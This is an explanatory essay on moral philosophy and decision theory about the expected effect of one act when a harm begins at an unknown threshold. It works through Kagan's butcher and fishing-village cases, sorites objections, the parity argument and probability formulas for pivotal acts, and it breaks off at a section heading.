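# Estimating the expected effect of one act when harm begins at an unknown threshold

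## Kagan's argument that a small chance of a large harm adds up

Some harms and benefits begin only when enough people have acted. A lake's fish population can recover from losing a certain number of fish each year, but it collapses if the losses pass some threshold. A chicken farm stays the same size if one customer turns vegetarian but shrinks if a hundred thousand do. In such cases, a person can often say, apparently truthfully, that one act more or less would change nothing, even though everyone's acts together do great damage. Moral philosophers usually call this a collective action problem. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, prefers "inefficacy cases" and gives voting, climate change and eating meat as examples.

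In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan developed the answer that later writers treat as standard. Each act has only a small chance of starting the harm, but the harm is large enough to make up for that. The expected harm of an act that will probably change nothing is therefore still its proportionate share of the damage.

The problem is hardest for consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Kagan begins with a case they can easily explain. A factory owner lets poisonous waste into a stream, and a girl downstream drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if the owner had disposed of the waste safely, so the act was wrong. In Kagan's second case, thousands of factories send toxins up tall smokestacks, and the wind scatters them so widely that nobody breathes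 in more than one molecule from any one plant. People still fall ill because the molecules accumulate, but each owner can say that a single molecule makes no difference to anyone's health. Consequentialists want to condemn the pollution for its results, but they cannot identify a harmful result of any one owner's act.

People with other moral views need an answer too. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points out that most rival theories also count an act's effects on welfare as reasons for or against it, even if other reasons can outweigh them. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, defend an approach like Kagan's from two premises that few people reject. The first is that we have reason to help others and not to harm them, in proportion to the size of the help or harm.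 The second is that a possible harm or benefit deserves more weight the more likely it is.

### Expected effect, average effect and prior

The *threshold* is the number of acts, or the level of some quantity, at which the large harm or benefit begins. In a *threshold case*, which Kagan calls a "triggering case", most acts change nothing, but the act that reaches the threshold changes a great deal. An act is *pivotal* if the total would have fallen short of the threshold without it. The *final total* is the number of acts that people eventually perform, not the number they have performed so far.

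The *expected effect* of an act is the size of each possible effect times its probability, added up. Someone who points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a stranger, and pulls the trigger, will probably hurt nobody. The expected effect is still one sixth of a death. Venkatesh uses a partly loaded gun to make the same point, that a consequentialist can condemn an act which will most likely turn out harmless. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, writes the general rule, for the value of an act's outcomes, as

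EV(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) × V(Oᵢ)

where A is the act, each Oᵢ is one of the outcomes it might have, P(Oᵢ | A) is the probability of that outcome if the person does A, and V(Oᵢ) is how good or bad the outcome would be. The sign Σ means that one adds up the products for all the outcomes.

Very small probabilities count in this sum in the same way as larger ones. Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, defended this against writers who thought a utilitarian should ignore tiny chances. He used an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, in a country that then had 200 million people. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is the average American's gain from that candidate's victory, times 200 million, divided by 100 million, or twice the average gain. Voting is then worthwhile if the average gain is more than half of what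 the voter gives up by voting. Parfit also gave the example of a nuclear engineer. He allowed that it may be silly to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but thought few of us would say the same about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million.

The *average effect* is the total effect of all the acts divided by the number of acts. It is usually much easier to calculate than the expected effect, because it requires only two totals and no probabilities. If 10,000 people give up chicken and farmers raise 250,000 fewer birds a year as a result, the average effect is 25 birds a year per person, regardless of whose choice was pivotal. As Budolfson reads it, the argument that Kagan and his predecessors gave is essentially the claim that in threshold cases the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all of them.

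To estimate the expected effect of one act, a person needs some view about where the threshold might be. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the threshold's possible locations before considering particular evidence. *Density* is how much of that probability falls on each unit of the scale around a given point. A *uniform prior* gives equal probability to equal stretches of the scale. If people know only that the threshold lies somewhere from the first act to the thousandth, a uniform prior gives each of the thousand places a probability of 1/1,000, so the density is the same everywhere. Someone who thinks the threshold is probably near 300 has a prior with high density around 300 and low density around 900.

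### One vegetarian in 10,000

The argument is older than Kagan's paper. Peter Singer had said in his book *Animal Liberation* that every new vegetarian reduces the demand for meat and so the number of animals farmers breed. Critics replied that one customer among millions is too few to affect production, and Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, conceded that he had misstated his case. But he argued that if a large number of vegetarians makes a difference, there must be points at which the difference occurs. Perhaps every 10,000 vegetarians mean one fewer chicken unit, with room for 20,000 birds. A new vegetarian would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one who saves 100,000 birds (which matches the unit's capacity if it raises five flocks a year), and a utilitarian should value that chance as much as the certainty of saving ten. Singer said he had no idea of the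 true figures. He added that the argument holds "as long as I have no idea" whether my own decision is the one that takes demand below the threshold.

Alastair Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, uses rounder numbers. He supposes that 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year. If all of them stopped, farmers would raise about 6.25 billion fewer birds a year, and if only one stopped, the industry would not respond. It must respond somewhere in between, and Norcross supposes that it cuts annual production by 250,000 birds for every 10,000 people who give up chicken. Each person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, which he calls morally and mathematically equivalent to sparing 25 for certain. If it took more people to trigger each cut, the result would be the same, because the cut would grow as the chance of triggering it shrank.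 He compares this chance to the chance that an airliner will need its lifejackets. For a given plane in a given week, that chance is far below 1 in 10,000, but passengers would still be outraged to learn that the airline had let the plane fly with useless ones.

Norcross adds a second argument that depends less on chance. If the number of vegetarians is growing anyway, someone who joins them brings the next threshold forward in time, even if someone else is the person who reaches it. Norcross gives no figures, but suppose 10,000 people convert each year. One extra convert then brings each later threshold forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. If the industry responds at once by cutting production by 250,000 birds a year, making that cut 53 minutes earlier spares about 25 birds. With one threshold a year, that is again 25 birds a year. Norcross makes an exception for the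 case where it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken, because a convert then has no chance of making a difference.

Both authors set the chance at one divided by the size of the block, but neither shows why it should be that number, as Kagan did.

### From shares of the harm to chances of causing it

Kagan rejects a quicker way to reach the same figure, which is to hold each of the n people who together cause a harm responsible for 1/n of it. A person's share of a joint result doesn't show what that person's act changed. He borrows a case of Parfit's in which five people save 25 lives and four would have been enough. Under this rule, each of the five has saved five lives, so it would be better to join the group as the unneeded fifth than to save one other person who will otherwise die, which is plainly wrong. The share of 1/n also appears in Kagan's own answer,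 but there it comes from multiplying a harm by a probability, so it changes when the probability does.

Kagan next distinguishes two ways an act can seem to make no difference. In threshold cases, one act triggers the harm and the others have no effect. In the other kind, every act changes something, such as the current in a torture machine, but by too little for anyone to feel. He argues that the second kind cannot exist, at least where the harm lies in how people feel, so he treats every collective action problem as a threshold case.

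Take the simplest one, with a single threshold. A number of people act and the harm follows. One of their acts set it off, nobody knows whose, and everyone else's act did nothing. Kagan gives the expected utility of one person's act, meaning the expected value of its good and bad results together, as

(1/n)(B + g/n) + ((n − 1)/n)(0 + g/n)

Here n is the number of people who act. B is the whole of the additional harm that results when all n of them do so, and g is the whole of the additional good, which he assumes they enjoy in equal parts, so that each act yields g/n. The first half of the sum is the case in which my act sets off the harm. It has probability 1/n, and in it I bring about all of B and collect my g/n. The second half is the case in which somebody else's act does it, with probability (n − 1)/n, and there my act adds nothing to the harm and I collect g/n all the same. Since I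 get g/n either way, the two halves combine to

g/n + B/n

When Kagan compares the two totals, he writes that B is greater than g, using B for the size of the harm. In the sum, B must be negative, or an act that risks disaster would come out better than a harmless one. Since B is negative and larger in size than g, the sum is below zero, so a consequentialist should condemn the act.

Another of Kagan's examples, a fishing village, can illustrate the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose 100 villagers each take one fish more than the lake can be relied on to replace. Each fish is worth $20 to the person who catches it, and the collapse of the fish stock costs the village $10,000. So n is 100, g is $2,000 and B is −$10,000. There is a 1/100 chance that a villager's fish brings in $20 and does $10,000 of damage, which contributes −$99.80 to the sum. There is a 99/100 chance that it brings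 in $20 and does no damage, which contributes $19.80. The total is −$80, or $20 less a hundredth of the cost of the collapse.

Kagan adds that, strictly, the figure measures the difference between acting and doing something else that would have avoided the risk. He also allows for harms that arrive in stages. If the collapse came in ten equal steps, each with its own threshold, an act that triggered one would do only a tenth of the damage, but any given act would be ten times as likely to trigger a step, so its expected harm would be the same.

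### The butcher's crates

Kagan explains the argument at length using the example of a butcher who sells chickens. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a person gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. If the butcher ordered one more bird from the farm after every sale, each purchase would do more harm than good. Butchers don't reorder after every sale, but they do take sales into account when deciding how many birds to order.

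So let chickens come in crates of 25. The butcher might start the day with 30 birds and order another crate when he is down to five. Whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23 makes no difference to him, and the twenty-fifth sale sends him to the telephone. Kagan pictures a lamp over the counter that shows green most of the time, yellow when 24 birds have gone and red at the twenty-fifth sale. A customer who saw green could buy with a clear conscience, and a customer who saw yellow would know that one more purchase condemns another 25 birds. Real counters have no lamp. All a customer can say is that the chance of making the twenty-fifth purchase is 1 in 25, and that the purchase, if it is the twenty-fifth, leads to the raising and killing of 25 chickens:

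(1/25) × 25 = 1

The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher telephoned after every sale.

Real customers do not know the size of the crate either, and Kagan's claim is that they have no need to. Call the number of sales between orders T. It might be 50, or 100, or 144, or it might not be an exact number at all, if the butcher orders whenever it looks as if about a crate's worth has gone. Whatever T is, the butcher wants neither to run out nor to pile up rotting birds, so the number he orders each time has to be about the number he has sold since the last time. Each purchase then has roughly a 1 in T chance of setting off an order for roughly T chickens, and

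(1/T) × T = 1

for every value of T. The unknown number appears once as the size of the order and once, upside down, as the chance of causing it. A customer can be quite ignorant of how likely a purchase is to matter and still know its expected effect.

T appears twice in the calculation, for different reasons. The order is about as large as the sales since the last order because of how shops usually manage their stock. A butcher who threw away half of every crate would have to order two birds for each one he sold, so the expected effect of a purchase would be two birds. The chance is 1 in T because of what the customer does not know. Kagan admits that the real chain is longer, with wholesalers who collect orders from many shops and farms that expand perhaps a thousand birds at a time, but he thinks the extra links do not change the essential point.

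Even when the expected effect of buying a chicken is one chicken, whether to buy it depends on how the harm compares with the benefit to the buyer. Aylsworth and Pham (2020) illustrate this in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence* with an example adapted from Norcross. A restaurant's chocolate mousse owes its taste to a substance that can come only from tortured puppies, and after every ten orders the manager tortures and kills one puppy to get enough for ten servings. A customer's order has a 1 in 10 chance of being the tenth. If h is the harm to the puppy, m the pleasure of the mousse and v the pleasure of a vegan chocolate bar, refraining has the higher expected value only when |h|/10 is greater than m − v, that is, when the harm is more than ten times the extra pleasure. Nobody doubts that it is here, but the comparison has to be made in each new case. This is one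 reason Aylsworth and Pham deny that people can use the threshold argument to decide what to do in collective action cases generally. Kagan settles the comparison for chickens by assuming that a bird suffers more than its buyer enjoys.

### Counting the day's whole sales

The lamp example is slightly inaccurate, and Kagan corrects it. Suppose exactly 25 people buy a chicken today. Every buyer makes a difference, including the first, because if any one of them had not bought a chicken, only 24 would have been sold and the butcher would have ordered nothing.

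Suppose that 67 people buy chickens and the butcher orders two crates. No single purchase makes a difference, because he would still order two crates after 66 sales. This is true even of the fiftieth purchase, which turns the lamp red, since without that buyer the next customer would have been the fiftieth. On a day when 150 people buy, if any one of them had stayed away, the butcher would have ordered five crates instead of six.

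| Chickens sold that day | Crates the butcher orders | Crates with one sale fewer | Chickens that depend on each purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 67 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 74 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 75 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| 76 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 150 | 6 | 5 | 25 |

Whether a purchase is pivotal therefore depends on the day's final total, not on the customer's place in the queue, so either every purchase that day is pivotal or none is. The individual effects on a given day do not add up to the number of chickens ordered. With 150 sales, 25 chickens depend on each purchase, which would make 3,750 birds, but the butcher ordered 150. With 67 sales, the individual effects add up to zero, but he ordered 50. The two figures match only over many days. If a regular customer buys one chicken a day for 25 days, and the daily totals happen to leave each possible remainder after division by 25 exactly once,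 the customer is pivotal on one of those days and responsible for 25 extra birds, or one per purchase.

The answer is the same as before the correction, which is why Kagan says the first version was a reasonable approximation. But the 1 in 25 is now the chance that the day's total sales will be a multiple of 25, rather than the chance of standing at a particular place in the line. A customer who knows her place in the line, even one who sees the yellow light, can't know whether her purchase matters unless she also knows how many people will come after her.

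In a footnote, Kagan mentions cases for which the first version was already correct. In these cases, each person has a 1 in n chance of setting off the harm whatever the others do, as when many people each spin the cylinder of a revolver and fire. The size of the group is then irrelevant, and only the person whose gun goes off makes a difference.

### The phone call and the equal chances

Kagan describes one situation in which his conclusion fails. An imaginary club, the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, telephones a customer before he goes shopping. The club proves to him that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The customer therefore knows that his purchase will bring the total to 67 and will not trigger an order. The expected effect on chickens is zero and he will enjoy the meal, so a consequentialist has no objection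 to his buying the bird. (Kagan leaves aside the effect of the customer's example on other people, which he thinks may often be decisive.) Kagan accepts this result because he thinks a consequentialist should not want to condemn an act known to have no bad results. He adds that customers do not normally receive such a call.

If the club had instead reported 74 other buyers, the expected effect of one more purchase would have been 25 chickens. Dividing the number of other purchases by 25 can leave 25 different remainders. The customer's purchase makes no difference for 24 of them and adds a whole crate for the other. If all 25 remainders are equally likely, the expected effect averages one chicken.

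Kagan's argument depends on that proviso, which he states when he corrects the picture of the queue. "In the absence of any special information", he writes, a buyer must assume that the total is as likely to be an exact multiple of 25 as to exceed one by any given number from 1 to 24. Each of these 25 possibilities therefore gets a probability of 1/25. Kagan gets this number by turning ignorance into equal probabilities, without using any fact about butchers or crates. His predecessors had recognized the same step. Singer has to have "no idea" whether his decision is the one that counts, and Norcross excludes the case in which too few people will ever convert. Parfit had warned in a footnote on voting that one should not assume every pattern of votes to be equally likely.

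Whether the step is fair depends on how much ordinary people know. Hedden thinks that shoppers know very little about where the thresholds are or how many others will buy, and so about how close they are to a threshold. Budolfson objects that people often know enough about a supply chain to tell that a threshold is very unlikely to be near. Kagan's two cases, having no information and getting a telephone call that reveals everything, leave out the wide range of partial knowledge in between.

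A butcher's thresholds recur every 25 sales, but the formula for a single threshold needs a stronger assumption. By Kagan's own correction, if 100 villagers each take an extra fish and the lake would have collapsed after 60, none of them is pivotal, because the collapse would have come without any one of them. So the 1/n in the formula has to be the probability that the threshold lies exactly at the final total. Given that the stock has collapsed, a uniform prior over the places from 1 to 100 makes that probability 1/100. If the villagers instead think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is somewhere in the first 50 fish, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other 50, the probability at 100 is 1/500. The average effect is still $100 of damage per fish, but the expected damage from one villager's fish falls to $20, which is exactly what the fish is worth.

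## Checking that the harm has a threshold

The calculations so far assume that somewhere on the scale one more act makes things worse. There must be such a point when the butcher orders by the crate, because he either telephones the farm or he doesn't. Other harms build up so gradually that no single act seems to leave anyone worse off. If no single act does, the chance of being pivotal is zero, and the formula for one act's expected effect reduces to the benefit of acting, g/n. Kagan accepts this, so he has to show that such harms are impossible.

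### A thousand switches

His test case, which he adapts from Parfit, is a torture machine with a thousand identical switches and a different person at each. With every switch off, the victim feels no pain. With every switch on, he is in agony, though his body suffers no lasting damage. Each switch adds so little current that he cannot tell whether it is on, however many of the others are. When 778 people flip their switches he suffers a great deal, but he would not notice if the number were 777. (Anyone who thinks a thousand steps too few can imagine a million.)

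Parfit said that each switch does a real harm which is too small to notice. Kagan thinks this may be true of some harms but finds it hard to believe of pain, since what is bad about pain is how it feels. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) calls the assumption behind Kagan's doubt the perceptibility principle, which says that only perceptible differences in harm matter morally.

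So Kagan argues instead that the case contradicts itself. State n is the situation with n switches on, and in each state we ask the victim whether he is in pain. In state 0 he answers no. The case assumes that he cannot feel any difference between one state and the next, so he must also answer no in state 1, in state 2, and so on up to state 1,000. But in state 1,000 he is in agony and would answer yes. At least one state must therefore feel different from the one before it.

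The change can be small. The victim might begin to hesitate, or report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He also doesn't have to detect it by comparing neighbouring states directly. State 67 might feel different from state 0 while state 66 does not, even if he can't tell 66 from 67. Some people would not call that a perceptible difference, and Kagan is willing to let them call it a difference in how the victim feels.

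### The heap of wheat

The reductio closely resembles a very old puzzle, the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into a heap. So two grains are not a heap, and repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) connects the puzzle with vague terms such as "bald", "tall" and "old", which have no clear line between the things they apply to and the things they don't. The premises look true and the reasoning looks valid, but the conclusion is false, and philosophers disagree about what to reject.

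Julia Nefsky (2011), in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, objected that Kagan had presented "a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof". Her reply, as Gunnemyr reconstructs it, has two parts. If the argument relies on the victim's reports, one can ask why they should match his sensations exactly, since someone who may answer only yes or no has to change his answer at some point, even if he feels nothing new there. If the argument leaves his reports out, it relies on the premise that a victim who is in no pain with n switches on is in no pain with n + 1. That premise has the same form as the premise that adding one grain never makes a heap. Anyone who rejects it simply because it leads to an absurd result should also conclude that one grain can make a heap and that losing one hair can make a man bald. Some philosophers do conclude this, but others would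 rather give up something else. Gunnemyr mentions Peter Unger, who accepted that there are no heaps, and Bertrand Russell, who denied that arguments in vague words can be valid or invalid.

Kagan noticed the resemblance to the sorites paradox. In a footnote he says that his argument does not solve the paradox, because the paradox requires only that no grain turns a non-heap into a heap, not that no grain makes a perceptible difference. This is a good distinction, but his main statement of the reductio relies on a yes-or-no question about whether someone is in pain, and "in pain" is as vague as "heap".

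Nefsky's objection leaves Kagan's conclusion unproved but does not refute it. Gunnemyr tries to settle the matter with three leading theories of vagueness. On the epistemic view, every vague word has a sharp boundary, but we don't know where it lies. Three-valued logic gives borderline statements a third value, "indefinite", between true and false. On supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. So "a man of 178 cm is tall" is neither true nor false, but "some height divides the tall from the rest" is true, because every precise definition of "tall" includes a cut-off. All three theories imply that a sharp boundary separates the states in which the victim is in pain from those in which he is not. But this may only be a boundary in how the word "pain" applies, and he may feel no difference when he crosses it. If only felt differences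 matter, we cannot use that boundary in the calculation.

### Exactly as painful

Hedden reaches Kagan's conclusion without relying on the victim's answers. The relation "exactly as painful as" is transitive, meaning that if state A is exactly as painful as state B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. So if every state were exactly as painful as the one before it, state 1,000 would be exactly as painful as state 0. But state 1,000 is far more painful, so at least one step must make a difference to the pain.

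If pain has a size, one can see this by adding up the steps. Write p(k) for how painful it is to have k switches on. Then

p(1000) − p(0) = [p(1) − p(0)] + [p(2) − p(1)] + … + [p(1000) − p(999)]

The left side is large, so the brackets on the right can't all be zero.

The victim may still be unable to tell which step makes the pain worse. "Cannot be told apart from" is not transitive, and Hedden thinks people who find the thousand harmless switches believable have confused it with "exactly as painful as". Similarly, two objects are not necessarily equally hot just because a thermometer gives the same reading for both. He also considers an animal that feels many levels of pain but cannot form judgments about them. It could not distinguish any two of its states, but the difference between slight and intense pain would still matter.

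Hedden does not claim to solve the sorites. The paradox is powerful because it is hard to believe that adding one grain can create a heap. It is much easier to believe that two neighbouring states differ very slightly in how painful they are. His argument depends on transitivity, which Larry Temkin has questioned for comparisons in general. Hedden replies that words like "larger" do not work as Temkin's counterexample requires, and he admits that little remains at this stage on which to base an argument.

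### Ten thousand travellers on a staircase

*No Free Lunch* (Barnett 2018) argues against harmless steps without going through a series of them one by one. It uses Parfit's case of ten thousand people in a desert, in pain from thirst. Ten thousand others can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared equally among the thirsty. Each pint gives every thirsty person one extra drop, which seems too little to relieve anyone's suffering. No Small Improvement is Barnett's name for the claim that adding or removing a single drop cannot make a person's suffering better or worse.

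Suppose the travellers come to a staircase of 10,000 steps, and one stands on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint of 10,000 drops. Before they drink, the traveller at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down one step while she goes to the top. The others each lose a drop, which by No Small Improvement does them no harm, and she gains almost a pint. The move should therefore reduce total suffering. But if the travellers are all alike, nothing relevant has changed, because each step still has one traveller on it.

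The only sensible conclusion is that some of the lost drops mattered. If suffering has a size, the losses of the other 9,999 travellers must add up to exactly what the first traveller gained.

In another version of Barnett's case, someone distributes 5,000 pints to relieve as much suffering as possible. No canteen holds more than a pint, so at least 5,000 travellers have some water. Taking one drop from each of them yields at least half a pint for somebody else. If losing a drop makes nobody's suffering worse, this improves on a distribution that was supposed to be the best, which is a contradiction. Barnett concedes that a person who thinks of suffering as imprecise can deny that there is a best distribution. The staircase doesn't require one, only the assumption that total suffering falls when one person's suffering is greatly relieved and nobody else's changes, and the judgment that reshuffling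 identical people doesn't help.

Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson, in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, show that the same idea can establish that equal suffering is transitive, which gives Hedden's premise some independent support. They also suggest how defenders of No Small Improvement could resist.

The staircase shows that some drops matter to some people, but my pint might add a drop at a level where it matters to nobody. Barnett therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the travellers will suffer more if I keep my pint. Keeping it still has an expected effect, because some drops matter and I don't know which.

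### Vague words and graded harms

Nefsky also questioned Kagan's fishing village, suggesting that perhaps no particular fish marks the boundary between a population with a healthy ability to replenish itself and one without. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, replies that only the word "healthy" is vague, not the number of offspring the fish will have. On Chappell's view, each fish taken from the lake, or every few fish, makes the population's prospects slightly worse. Chappell's general principle is that what matters morally is how the world is, and vagueness is a feature of how we describe it.

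The principle is persuasive for pain and for fish, but less so for fairness. In another of Nefsky's examples, two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of water, and a fair division gives them roughly equal amounts. A few drops either way do not seem to make the division any less fair. Chappell calls this a more compelling case, but suspects that even here each drop away from perfect equality might make the division very slightly less fair.

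Chappell's later paper *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) lists the mistake he found in Nefsky's argument along with others. One mistake on the list is to round a tiny chance down to zero, which Parfit had already warned against. Another is to claim that a system responds to large changes but never to small ones, even though enough small changes make a large one. A third is to assume that because the first step in a series may do nothing, all the later steps do nothing too. Chappell finds this third mistake in Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that one person's greenhouse gas emissions do no harm.

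The last item on the list is to mistake luck for the absence of a threshold. Nefsky imagined a meter that registers only whole kilovolts, while someone raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Close to one kilovolt, some mechanical fluctuation may tip the reading at any moment, so she denied that the last nanovolt was responsible. Chappell agrees about the last nanovolt. But given the fluctuation that actually occurred, there was some lowest voltage at which the reading would have changed. Luck makes the threshold harder to predict without removing it. (If the voltage was already well above that level, no single nanovolt was pivotal, just as no single purchase was on the butcher's day of 67 sales.)

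### Outcomes that are neither better, worse nor equal

Hedden denies that every collective harm has a threshold. His argument shows that some state is not exactly as good as the one before, but that doesn't always mean it is worse. The two states may instead be at what philosophers call *parity*, where neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. For example, a job in philosophy may be neither better nor worse than a job in journalism, and an extra $100 for the philosopher may not settle the choice, as it would if the jobs were exactly equal.

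In the original torture machine, only the intensity of one kind of pain varies, so the switches cannot together cause agony unless at least one of them makes the outcome worse. Hedden changes the machine so that each switch raises the intensity by one unit and also changes the kind of pain, from throbbing to burning or back again. Suppose that burning pain of intensity 2 is on a par with throbbing pain of intensity 1 or 3, and likewise all the way up. Then no single switch makes the outcome worse, although all of them together turn a slight pain into agony. Hedden thinks climate change may be similar, because a little more warming helps some people and animals and harms others, and there may be no exact way to weigh the benefits against the harms.

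Even so, a calculation is possible. Hedden uses a rule he takes from Caspar Hare, called Prospectism. One first lists every consistent way of filling in the gaps in the ranking, so that each outcome gets a number. An act is permissible only if, on at least one of these ways, no alternative has a higher expected value. Suppose n people have switches, and I think it equally likely that 0, 1, 2 or any other number of the rest, up to n − 1, will flip theirs. If I don't flip mine, the possible outcomes run from O₀ to Oₙ₋₁, where the subscript is the number of switches on. If I do, they run from O₁ to Oₙ. Each has probability 1/n, so everything in the middle cancels:

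EV(flip) − EV(don't flip) = (1/n)[V(Oₙ) − V(O₀)]

However one fills in the ranking, Oₙ is worse than O₀, so the result is negative and the rule forbids flipping.

Not everyone accepts the rule. Miriam Schoenfield's principle permits a person to choose either option if they are certain that neither will turn out better than the other. Hedden grants that it is odd to forbid an act known not to make things worse. Prospectism would permit me to flip if I knew exactly how many others would.

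### One step, many steps or no definite step

The same cancellation works for ordinary harms, so the shape of the harm makes no difference to someone who knows nothing about what others will do. The table gives the expected harm from flipping one switch, using invented numbers for a machine with 1,000 switches that does 1,000 units of harm in all. In the first case, the number of other people who flip is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, and in the second, anything from 700 to 799.

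| How the harm rises | 0 to 999 others | 700 to 799 others |
|---|---|---|
| Every switch adds 1 unit | 1 | 1 |
| Every 20th switch adds 20 units | 1 | 1 |
| The 750th switch adds all 1,000 units | 1 | 10 |
| The 300th switch adds all 1,000 units | 1 | 0 |
| One switch from the 690th to the 710th adds all 1,000 units, but there is no fact about which | 1 | 0 or 10, depending on where one puts the threshold |

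If the harm has one sharp threshold, knowing roughly what the final total will be can multiply the expected effect of one act by ten or reduce it to zero. The same knowledge doesn't change the expected effect when the harm is graded or has many evenly spaced thresholds.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Hedden allows that the harm might have a threshold at an indeterminate point. He suggests treating this much as he treats parity, by condemning an act that does worse on every acceptable placement of the threshold. That gives a clear answer in the first column but not necessarily in the second, where the expected harm from flipping is zero if the threshold is at 695 and large if it is at 705.

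Pummer, in *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, has some sympathy with the epistemic view, on which vagueness is only ignorance. On that view, a person could put a prior over the 21 places and calculate as usual. If the indeterminacy is real, Pummer suggests that it is a reason not to act, but he leaves open how much that reason weighs, so we can't yet put a number on it in the calculation.

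## Calculating the chance that one act crosses the threshold

If harm begins at a single sharp threshold, one act makes a difference only if everyone else's acts total exactly one fewer than the threshold. The act's expected effect therefore depends on the probability of that total.

Write T for the threshold and S for the final total of everyone else's contributions. The *gap* is the difference between them, G = T − S. An act that adds one unit is pivotal when the gap is exactly 1, so if H is the size of the harm,

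expected effect = H × P(G = 1)

The same formula works for benefits. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, gives the example of a traffic signal that City Hall will install once enough residents have asked for it, though nobody knows how many that is. He calls a request a "lost cause" if the gap is larger than 1 and "redundant" if the others have already closed it. To find the chance of being pivotal, he adds up all the ways in which the gap can be 1:

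P(G = 1) = Σ P(S = x − 1) × P(T = x)

where x runs through the possible thresholds. Suppose a resident thinks City Hall will act on the second letter with probability 0.2, on the third with probability 0.5 and on the fourth with probability 0.3. She also expects one letter from other people with probability 0.5, two with probability 0.3 and three with probability 0.2. Her own letter is pivotal with probability

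0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.31

She may multiply the probabilities like this only if the number of other letters is no guide to where the threshold is.

### Tonnes, degrees and vote shares

Many thresholds lie on a continuous scale, where the gap has no chance of taking any one exact value. An act of size a is then pivotal if the gap is more than 0 but no more than a. For a small act, the probability of this is the density of the gap at zero, f(0), times the size of the act, so

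expected effect ≈ H × f(0) × a

Suppose that farms drain phosphorus into a lake, and that algae will take over once the total reaches an unknown threshold. If the probability density of the gap between the current total and the threshold is 0.0002 per kilogram near zero, a farm that adds 50 kilograms has a 1% chance of triggering the takeover. If the algae would do $10 million of damage, the farm's expected effect is $100,000 of damage.

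*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) applies the same rule to two-party elections. The scale is one party's share of the vote, the threshold is one half, and each of n votes moves the share by 1/n. The chance of casting the decisive vote is therefore p(0.5)/n, where p(0.5) is the density of the vote share at one half.

They also address the objection that recounts and disputes can blur the line between winning and losing, as in Florida's 2000 election. Suppose a party's chance of being declared the winner climbs gradually from 0 to 1 as its true share goes from 49.5% to 50.5%. Each vote in that range then raises the party's chance slightly without being sure to decide the result, and these rises add up to 1. If the share is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, one vote still adds p(0.5)/n to the party's chance on average. The formula therefore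 remains a good approximation when chance affects the outcome near the threshold, as long as the disputed range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the total.

### Where 1/n comes from

If a person has a uniform prior over the thresholds from 1 to n, every P(T = x) in McBride's sum is 1/n. As long as the others' total is certain to be from 0 to n − 1, the probabilities for that total add up to 1, so the chance of being pivotal is 1/n whatever the person expects the others to do. Kagan's formula for a single threshold is the case in which the others' total is known to be n − 1.

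The equal probabilities can instead belong to the others' total, as they did in Hedden's calculation for the torture machine. *Utilitarianism and Voting* imagines an election with 1,001 voters, in which your vote is decisive if the other 1,000 split evenly. The favourite can get anything from 0 to 1,000 of their votes, and if all 1,001 results are equally likely, the chance of a tie is 1/1,001. (The article calls such a flat distribution very unrealistic.)

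With any other prior over the threshold, the chance of being pivotal varies with the others' total. But the chances still have a fixed sum. Let pₖ be the probability that the threshold is at k. If exactly k − 1 others act, one more act is pivotal with probability pₖ. Now imagine adding acts one at a time, from the first to the nth. The threshold can be in only one place, so the chances add up without overlapping:

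p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = P(T ≤ n)

The chance that an act crosses the threshold, averaged over all n positions, is P(T ≤ n)/n. If the threshold is certain to be among the first n acts, this average is 1/n, whatever the shape of the prior. If there is a 60% chance that n acts are enough to cause the harm, it is 0.6/n.

Budolfson quotes an early use of this kind of calculation by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who in 1971 discussed people who cheat on their use of gas. Gibbard said that the combined effect of n cheats is the sum of n separate effects: the effect of one cheat in a world with no others, the effect of one more in a world that already has a cheat, and so on. If the total is calamitous, at least one act does harm, as with the thousand switches. Gibbard then has the utilitarian divide the total by n to estimate the effect of a single act, but a real cheat lives in only one of those n worlds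 and usually has some idea which one. Gibbard partly allowed for this by adding the condition that the system is likely to be under strain even if everyone cooperates.

Budolfson proposes replacing 1/n with the actual probability that one act triggers the effect. He says this probability depends somewhat on how many people act, but much more on how far the total is likely to be from the threshold.

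### A thousand villagers

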